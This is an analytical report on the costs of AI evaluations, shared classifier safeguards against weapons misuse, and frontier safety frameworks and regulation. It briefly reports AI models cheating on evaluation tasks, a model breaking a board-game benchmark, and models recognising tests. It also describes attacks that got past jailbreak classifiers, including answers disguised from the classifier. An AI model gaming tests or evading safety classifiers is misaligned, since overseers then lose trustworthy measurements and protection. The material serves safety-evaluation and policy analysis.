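How much labs save by sharing an evaluation protocol depends on how much of an evaluation's cost is one-time and how much recurs with each release. Published figures allow a rough estimate, but most are for public benchmarks rather than the private tests labs use for dangerous abilities.

### What each step costs

Testers first define a threat, meaning who might do harm and what ability the model would have to supply. They write tasks that require that ability, and often pay people to attempt the same tasks as a human baseline. Then they connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. Finally they run the model, score its attempts and decide what the scores mean.

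| Step | What labs can share | What each new model still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | A description of the harm and the skills it takes | A check for new ways to cause the harm |
| Writing tasks | The tasks and the computer environments they run in | Nothing, until models outgrow the tasks |
| Human baselines | People's times and success rates | Nothing, unless the test compares people with and without the model |
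| Equipping the model | The scaffold | Choosing and adjusting a setup |
| Running | The code | Computing for every attempt |
| Scoring | The marking scheme and any automated judge | Judging every attempt and reviewing odd ones |
| Interpreting | Methods of analysis and agreed thresholds | A decision about this model |

Writing evaluation tasks takes a lot of labor. *AgentSynth* (2025) compares several sets of tasks for AI agents. TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, took 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. At the paper's rate of $25 an hour for graduate students, the full set would cost $75,000. OSWorld's shorter computer tasks took about 4.4 hours each. Experts in weapons or hacking would charge far more than students.

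AI can do some of this work. *AgentSynth* generates computer tasks for about ten cents apiece. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are apparently much better at producing more tasks of a familiar kind than at working out what to test.

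The best figures on human baselines come from METR's work on "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein guessed that baselines for the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He said that creating the tasks was the most expensive part of the work.

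Human baselines cost much less for simpler tasks, but even then researchers may go without one. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that one human attempt at each of its 110 document and spreadsheet tasks would cost $4,950 in total, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, and it reports no controlled human baseline.

Running the tests is the obvious recurring cost. A run of the 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, cost between $166 and about $800, depending on the agent and model. Harder tests cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, at about $9,500, including $1,320 for an AI judge to grade the work. Because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a reliable result takes repeated runs, and eight PaperBench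 runs would cost over $75,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that teams also rerun tests after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model.

Researchers can cut the computing needed for a simple question set by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best general method for agent tests cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* instead predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run early. On three benchmarks, this saved computing while largely preserving agents' scores and rankings. The method is riskier for safety testing, because a predictor trained on older agents might stop a run just before a new model did something no earlier one could.

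Evaluating each new model also takes staff time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that takes at least one to two weeks. Staff arrange access, learn how the model behaves, choose a scaffold using a small practice set, and then launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. The attempts should finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review attempts in which the model may have cheated. A common protocol doesn't remove this work, but practice could make it faster, much as Boeing reduced rework at its B-17 plant.

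When a test involves people, its largest costs can also recur with each new model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a program with the help of one of two models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR could compare these results with a later model's, but it would have to recruit new people to work with that model.

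### How long a shared test has to last

The average cost of one test per release is roughly:

c = F/(k·L) + a/L + r

*F* is the cost of building the test, *k* is the number of labs sharing it, and *L* is the number of releases for which it stays useful. Each lab spends *a* to fit the shared test to its own systems and *r* to run it for each release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs $300,000 to build and $40,000 to run. A lab that builds it alone and uses it for six releases pays $90,000 per release. If five labs split the cost of building it and each spends $50,000 adapting it, each pays about $58,000 per release. If the test lasted only two releases, a lab alone would pay $190,000 per release and a sharing lab $95,000, so sharing saves more per release when tests stop being useful sooner.

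Sharing can also shorten a test's useful life, because more people see the tasks and may pass them on. If a private test would last six releases but a shared one only two, the sharing lab pays $95,000, compared with $90,000 for a private test. The savings from sharing therefore depend as much on how long the test lasts as on how many labs use it.

### Shared software and results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, the agent and a scoring method. Inspect connects to models from different companies, runs the attempts and logs them. Other groups have written a growing collection of ready-made tests for it.

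*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, uses the evaluation software Inspect. Its developers chose Inspect for its logs, ready-made tests and compatibility with many models. But Inspect recorded each model's usage without converting it to dollars, and it had no tools for combining several tests into one score or leaderboard, so the developers had to build those parts themselves.

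METR replaced its own software with Inspect in January 2026 and expanded its set of tasks at the same time. METR (2026) then published revised estimates for many models it had already tested, most of them within the earlier margins of error. An organization that adopts a common tool has to redo old measurements if it wants to compare new models with earlier ones, and this work is the adaptation cost *a* in the formula.

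Labs and researchers can share results as well as software. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that a lab, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same test because nobody publishes the detailed results. It promotes a common format, Every Eval Ever, and logs from Inspect and other tools can be converted to it. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. This claim seems too optimistic for agent tests, since using a result twice halves the cost per use and shortening the test can save more than that. The claim is more plausible for tests that involve training a model, because there is no general way to shorten them.

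Reusing evaluation results would help outside researchers more than the labs. A lab about to release a model can't reuse other people's results for that model, because nobody else has tested it. It can only save the work of testing the older models it uses for comparison.

Inspect very probably saves new users from rewriting code that others have already written, but no organization has published its staff hours before and after adopting it, so the size of the saving is unknown.

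### Common benchmarks and joint government tests

AILuminate, released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, goes further than Inspect because it standardizes the test itself. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts, published half of them for practice and kept the rest secret for official tests. AI models mark the answers, and each system receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". No system in the first results received the top grade.

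A company that uses AILuminate doesn't have to write prompts or build a system to judge the responses, and a customer can compare grades from different companies. But most of the test consists of single questions like those an ordinary user might ask. It doesn't measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, so it replaces only a small and relatively cheap part of what a frontier lab does before a release. The grades also depend largely on how a system compares with reference models. If MLCommons later chooses safer reference models, a system could lose its grade even if it hasn't become more dangerous.

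In November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean government AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a trial for an international network of such institutes. They found that small differences in how they set up a test could change its results, so sharing a list of questions was not enough to make their scores comparable.

In a second exercise, led by Singapore, institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both AI judges and people mark the answers. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others. Labs could in principle share the translation and marking, but both had to be partly redone for each language, with translations that made sense locally and people to check the AI judges.

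In 2025 the network turned to agents, testing them for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The stated purpose of the tests was to improve the methods, not to compare models. None of the three exercises included an estimate of money or time saved, and they probably cost more than one institute working alone would have spent. They are better understood as an investment in F, which will pay off only if the institutes use the resulting methods many times.

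### Labs testing each other, and outside assessors

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests of dangerous or deceptive behavior on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

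Neither lab adopted the other's protocol, and they did not aim for exact comparisons because each knew its own models far better and had different access to them. Someone who knows a model well can choose a setup that brings out its abilities, while a newcomer may mistake a setup problem for a limitation of the model. The exercise therefore added work for both labs rather than reducing their costs, but it gave them more protection through a second set of tests that might reveal a problem their own had missed.

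In October 2025, Anthropic open-sourced Petri, one of the tools used in this kind of work. Petri uses AI agents to probe how a model behaves in many simulated situations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions it as a way to do the simpler part of testing whether models would take catastrophic actions in practice.

METR also helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers trying to standardize the terms of outside assessments, such as what access an assessor gets and what it must disclose. METR's summary for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 shows why those terms matter. METR (2026) reports that it worked without pay, had ordinary programming access to the model, and relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR recorded its observations on September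 23. In October, it completed a separate assessment of an early version of the same model, based on much more internal information.

A standard agreement on access could have avoided some of that duplication. METR says it has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar API behavior for each unreleased model. Labs could make this work easier for every assessor without anyone having to agree first on which tests to run.

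### Why tests have to be replaced

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks as models saturate the old ones. In its first set, most tasks took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger set in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* for the three months ending in February described even that set as nearly saturated. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

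Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests because a lab often needs to show that a model can't do something. Understanding AI notes that once Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, testers could no longer estimate a firm upper limit on its abilities. They could see it was better than earlier models but not by how much.

Longer tasks need longer baselines. If people succeed on a fraction s of their attempts, each attempt takes h hours, and the wage is w, then one successful baseline costs about:

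w·h/s

In METR's original study, people succeeded on 95% of their attempts at the shortest tasks but only about half of their attempts at the longer ones. If half of attempts at an eight-hour task succeed and the wage is $100 an hour, one successful baseline costs $1,600. The length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. At the same wage and success rate, a successful baseline for a 64-hour task would cost $12,800, or $25,600 if only a quarter of attempts succeeded. Rein expects longer tasks to need rarer and more expensive experts who fail more often.

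Testers can hold this cost down by choosing different tasks, but some of these choices make the test less useful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. A single mistake can end a real hacking attempt, so a lab learns less about real attacks from a test that leaves out such tasks.

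Test material can also leak into the data that developers use to train models, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. METR (2026) keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Leaving out the public tasks makes little difference for most models but cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR thinks the high scores behind that difference were legitimate, so it doesn't prove a leak, but METR could not have made the comparison without private tasks. Keeping tasks private also adds work. When METR tests an openly available model, it has to find a computing provider that will keep no record of the tasks.

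Labs can share some of the work of finding bad tests. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a public audit of benchmark quality, in October 2026. Epoch had recently learned that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch's benchmarks, which was based on board games. One audit that exposed such a flaw could save every user of the test from paying to run it.

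Models' growing ability to recognize tests also lowers the protection that a fixed protocol buys.

Governments could also add to the cost. In January 2026, METR researchers published a guide for lab staff covering separate rules in California, the European Union, New York and Illinois. If all four authorities accept the same test results but require different reports, a lab spends more staff time on writing. If each requires a different test setup, the lab has to pay for four sets of runs, and the joint government tests suggest that the scores may not agree.

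### Cheaper computing is not learning

Roodman and Bye estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average, which would cut some testing costs even at a lab that learned nothing. The price drops by about 66% a quarter when models first reach a score and by about 32% a quarter two years later. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

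Suppose a lab paid $1,320 to have an AI judge grade a test last year and pays $400 this year. If the price of judging has fallen at Epoch's average rate, anyone could now buy the same grading for about $100. The lab's bill fell by 70%, which is less than the market price fell, so the drop is not evidence that the lab learned from experience. The lab may also be using more computing than it needs to.

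However, Epoch's estimate can't serve as the standard for a whole evaluation. The five benchmarks in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) cover mathematics, science and games of skill, not long tasks for agents. Other methods also give very different rates. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

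*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds slower declines in the prices AI companies post. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52%. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more text for each task. These results are less contradictory than they look, because Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while a buyer who keeps moving to better models may spend the savings on longer reasoning.

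METR (2026) distinguishes between finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed score and spending more until the score stops improving. Studies of falling prices use the first method, but safety testers usually need the second because they want to know the most a model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both its measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. Cheaper computing may therefore lead a lab to test more thoroughly instead of spending less.

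The toolkit built for *AstaBench* calculates costs from logged usage by a method that stays constant over time, which makes it easier to separate the effect of labs' growing experience from that of falling prices. Records of staff hours and failed runs would be even more useful. If a lab new to a protocol needed three weeks to test a model that an experienced lab could test in one, the price of computing could not explain the difference. Nobody has published such a comparison. For now, the case for savings from shared protocols rests on how evaluation costs divide between building and running, not on a measured fall in costs.

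### Standardizing now or later

Supporters of early standards can point out that evaluation is expensive and that much of it is repetitive. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a portable way to evaluate agents, cites an estimate that tests can consume 10% to 15% of what an organization spends on running language models in its products. Without a common setup, two labs may get different scores for the same ability and argue about the methods instead of the risk. The longer each lab builds its own system, the more results it will have to redo if it later switches.

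The opposing argument is that experts still disagree about what the best-known measurements mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR itself found that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the data could lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35% and double the horizon at which they succeed 80% of the time.

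Uncertainty about the human baselines adds to this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule based on the trend would therefore be fairly safe from this error, but a rule that applied above a particular number of hours could cover or miss a model because of how quickly a few contractors worked.

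Whole methods can become obsolete within a year or so. METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly deciding when they could use it. By February 2026 it considered that design unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part or held back the work that AI would help with most. Others were running several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a good measure of the speedup. If a government had required labs to run the original study, they might still be paying for it.

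David and Rothwell argue that trying several reactor designs shows which one is worth repeating, and the same applies to evaluations. But labs can standardize an evaluation in parts. Inspect works with any set of tasks, and METR kept its basic measure when it changed both its software and its tasks. Common software, log formats and terms of access can outlast any one test, so the case for waiting to standardize them is weak. It is much stronger for particular tasks and for scores that trigger a legal duty.

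Standard tasks could still be worth having if the protocol specified when to retire them, for example once several labs' models could do nearly all of them. The common setup would also need some flexibility. A fixed limit on computing might be generous for one generation of models and too low to show what the next can do, so the protocol could require scores at several limits. Each release would cost more to test, but the scores would show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test stopped too soon.

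## Common designs for AI safeguards and safety rules

A lab runs a safety test a few times per release, but a safeguard runs on every request, so a better safeguard design saves money for as long as people use the model. The best public records of these savings are for classifiers that check requests and answers for help with weapons.

### A safeguard that became much cheaper

Anthropic's first design used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. Staff wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, called a constitution, and AI models turned it into training examples (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). To cover a new danger, staff could edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

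This system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests it refused. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In the paper's best-known result, attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests, so the paper doesn't show that one system both resisted human attackers that well and added so little computing and so few refusals.

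In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the older type of system with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
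| One classifier reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older system still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add less than 1%.

The first change made the safeguard more expensive. Some attackers had disguised an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question, and reading both together made this harder. The savings came from checking most conversations cheaply. The average cost of screening a conversation is:

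c = c₁ + q·c₂

The average compute per conversation is c = c₁ + qc₂, where c₁ is the compute for the first check, c₂ is the compute for the second, and q is the share of conversations that go on to the second. In the third design, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations, so c was 0.43 of c₂. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model computes while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on 5.5% of conversations, so c is about 0.055 of c₂, roughly an eighth of the third design's figure.

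The evidence for this saving is fairly good. Attackers found one serious flaw in the final version in about 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Protection therefore probably didn't fall, but the test is too small to show how much it improved, and the attackers' questions and rewards changed between rounds. Expert attackers outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

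The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own comparison the older system's rate was only 0.073%.

The cost figures cover only computing, not the work of the paper's 29 authors or the more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, although a company with heavy traffic would probably recover those costs quickly. Not all of the saving came from experience with safeguards. Cost fell by a factor of about 43 from the most expensive design to the final one. A factor of three came from replacing the expensive classifier with one built on a newer model, and a team new to the problem could have had part of that gain. The remaining factor of about 14 came from the new structure and other engineering.

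### Whose learning it was

Most of this looks like learning within one firm. Several people worked on both papers. The second team reused the first team's training methods and its procedure for testing attacks, and started from weaknesses that Anthropic's own testing had found. The team kept much of its experience, unlike Lockheed, which lost experience when workers changed jobs.

Some useful ideas came from outside Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research on probes and note that OpenAI already used a filter that takes little compute to decide which conversations needed a more compute-intensive check. OpenAI's filter screens for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's first check screens for jailbreak attempts. Since OpenAI described its system first, the resemblance isn't evidence that OpenAI saved money by learning from Anthropic. No other lab appears to have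 published its costs before and after adopting Anthropic's design.

Another lab could still copy much from the two papers, including the method for generating training data, the two-stage structure and the formula for training the probe. But each lab would have to train its own probe, and retrain it for each new model, because a probe works only on the model whose internal numbers it reads.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $1 billion a year on computing for its customers. A safeguard that adds 23.7% to that spending costs $237 million a year, and one that adds 0.8% costs $8 million. If the better design costs $20 million to develop, splitting the cost among five such labs saves each a one-time $16 million, while learning that the design works could save each $229 million every year. Labs can get most of the benefit if the design is published, without agreeing to use the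 same product.

### What a common flaw would cost

If every lab had used Anthropic's 2025 design, the attacks that beat it would probably have worked on all of their models. The risk of a shared defect like this was an argument for building several reactor designs. The argument is weaker for safeguards against weapons misuse, because an attacker needs to beat only one lab's safeguards.

Suppose that any one design has a 5% chance of an undiscovered flaw that lets an attacker through. If five equally capable labs use five independent designs, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is:

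1 - 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With one common design, the chance is 5%. A common design is safer by this measure unless sharing raises the chance of a flaw to more than 23%. Sharing might do that, since attackers would gain more by beating the design and have more places to practice. But five labs would also be looking for flaws in the same system, and the weakest lab would have the same safeguard as the strongest.

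Diversity in safeguards matters more for keeping services running. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, its customers could turn to other companies' models. If all the leading models had used the same faulty safeguard, a government might have restricted them all at once.

Even a good classifier also gives no protection if a company turns it off by mistake. A setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's biology classifiers for 11 months from May 2025 on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access, and the same setting turned off the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's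 own teams or safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The 2025 tests had already revealed a smaller fault of this kind. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because an error let attackers see a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Labs that share a classifier design should therefore share a check that every route to the model passes through the classifier. This would add a requirement, but a small burden compared with leaving 133 million exchanges unscreened.

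### The rules in late 2026

Labs decide which safeguards a model needs partly through frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for which dangerous abilities to look for and what to do when they find them. The frameworks from Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework) all began as voluntary promises.

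California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates a separate state office to oversee developers.

The European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies meet the requirements of its AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the requirements the code covers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests the chapter may shape what other countries expect of developers.

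Formal standards are less specific to frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organization should manage AI, including its policies, responsibilities and internal audits. A company can be certified as having a process for managing risk and still have a weak classifier. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for standards under the AI Act. Those standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so the Code is the closest thing Europe has to a technical standard for frontier models.

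### Where one document can serve several rules

Anthropic's own policy, the EU Code and SB 53 overlap in their main duties:

| Duty | Anthropic's policy | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it and review it every year |
| Report on each model | Publish a system card | Give the AI Office a model report | Publish a report, which can be part of a system card |
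| Later risk assessment | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Keep the model report up to date | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Outside evaluation | An oversight body may request a review of the risk report | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but the developer must describe any outside evaluators' role |

California's rule on system cards avoids duplication by letting a developer cover the required subjects in a document it was going to publish anyway. New York's amended law should require little extra writing from a company that already complies with California's, but the company will also have to deal with another agency.

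The European report is harder to combine with the others because it is written for a regulator, and a company can give a regulator details that it wouldn't want a competitor or an attacker to see. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, but need to publish only summaries, and only when publication helps to reduce risk. A lab that prepares both a public system card and a confidential model report repeats some of the writing, but the confidential report may contain evidence that would never appear in the system card.

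Labs would save far more work if authorities accepted the same tests than if they only shared a report form. Suppose, with invented figures, that gathering evidence on a model takes 200 staff-days and writing it up for one authority takes 20. A lab reporting to three authorities would need 260 staff-days if all three accepted the same evidence, and 660 if each required its own tests.

Anthropic has proposed a national law that would require developers to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already produces all three, so the law would cost it much less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. A national law could also replace state laws and remove some of the protection they provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays criticism that a bill Anthropic later drafted would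 have overridden significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Merging rules saves the most when one duplicates another, and New York's rules nearly duplicate California's.

### Reusing an earlier assessment

The EU Code contains the nearest thing in AI to approving a reactor design once and building it many times. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. For example, it can skip the independent outside evaluation and the published summaries.

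The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets conditions on both the earlier model and the new one. The earlier model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about how that model works, which usually means having built it. The new model must create no materially different dangers, score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known differences that would make it riskier. If the earlier model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

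This provision can save a lot of assessment work on smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, much as Anthropic saved work by reusing its Fable 5 assessment for Opus 5. It doesn't help with the most capable new models, which take the most work to assess. It also doesn't let one lab rely on another's assessment unless it can inspect the internals of the other lab's model.

Saturated tests can make a more capable model look no better than the earlier one. A developer could then reuse an old assessment when a new one is needed. The rule should therefore require tests that the earlier model often fails.

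An assessment can also cover future models in advance. Anthropic tried this in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion of very low risk would also apply to later models within a defined scope. This saves work as long as later models stay within that scope, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to every model that relies on it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from biological weapons as very low while the contractors' classifiers were off. The company raised the rating to low after discovering this.

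### Whether the rules only tighten

If AI had a strict cost ratchet, each new version of a lab's framework would be longer and more demanding than the last. The main changes at two labs are more mixed:

| | Anthropic, version 2 to version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Regular risk reports; a public plan for future safety work; an oversight body's power to request outside review; a separate framework for legal compliance | Reports on safeguards; a watch list of less developed risks |
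| Weakened | The threshold for help with novel weapons | Nuclear and radiological risks moved to the watch list; safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Removed | A commitment to slow or stop on its own if it can't show that risks are acceptable | Persuasion as a tracked risk |

The changes were six additions, three weakened rules and two removals. Counting them gives too much weight to the additions, since five of the six mainly produce documents or reviews. The commitment to stop could have delayed a model for months, which would have cost Anthropic more than producing many reports. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added to its framework, for example by covering harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

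Safety documents seem to be accumulating, while labs loosen some of the promises that could cost them the most. American utilities, by contrast, couldn't rewrite the rules that delayed their nuclear plants. OpenAI's clause about rivals explicitly makes competition a possible reason to loosen its commitments, although the company promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

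Anthropic changed its weapons threshold after its models had become much more capable. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it also excludes models that might have met the old threshold. The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

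Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies need some freedom to relax their rules, because nobody would write strict ones if they could never be changed. But he thinks labs should meet a much higher standard before changing a rule that is about to affect them, and should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to consider mistaken. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's changes as necessary for flexibility. The backfit rule addresses a similar problem in nuclear regulation by requiring the regulator to justify new demands, and a lab could require the same kind of justification from itself before dropping a rule. SB 53 goes partway by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

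Legal enforcement may also encourage labs to promise less. The critic Mowshowitz discusses says Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on internal use of models. If a state can punish a company for breaking a published promise, the company has a reason to limit the document the state enforces to the promises it is most sure it can keep. The lab then maintains two frameworks, and the stricter one is harder to enforce.

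Labs still accept burdensome restrictions after something goes wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of its own use of AI. The company also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Whether such restrictions only accumulate depends on whether Anthropic later removes the ones that turn out not to help.

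### Whether longer reports gave more assurance

Anthropic's risk reports give a rough indication of what the growing number of documents has achieved. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz found almost all of it new and worth having, but describes it as one more long document to read every few months.

In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report didn't adequately support this. METR explains that Anthropic's tests had saturated, so its finding about what the models could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Describing those tests in more detail would not have strengthened that finding.

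In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that rating was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

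A safety report is less useful when it relies on a model's limited capability, because that is the one source of reassurance a lab is working to remove. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic can't apply the report's conclusion to it, however much work went into the report. The reviewers also saw examples missing from the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

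Still, the October review is limited evidence about what reports can achieve. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested only minor changes. The higher risk rating doesn't mean the August report was worse than February's. A company that looks harder for problems should expect to find some, and the discovery about the contractors' classifiers made the record more accurate even though it was bad news.

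Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company judged that its models hadn't reached it. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more access, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement could directly affect costs, because Anthropic plans to have several expensive protections in place by the time its models reach the threshold, including unusually strong security and central logs of all critical AI development.

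In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This motive was reasonable, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But because of the redactions, other labs can't copy the best parts of the assessment and outsiders can't check them.

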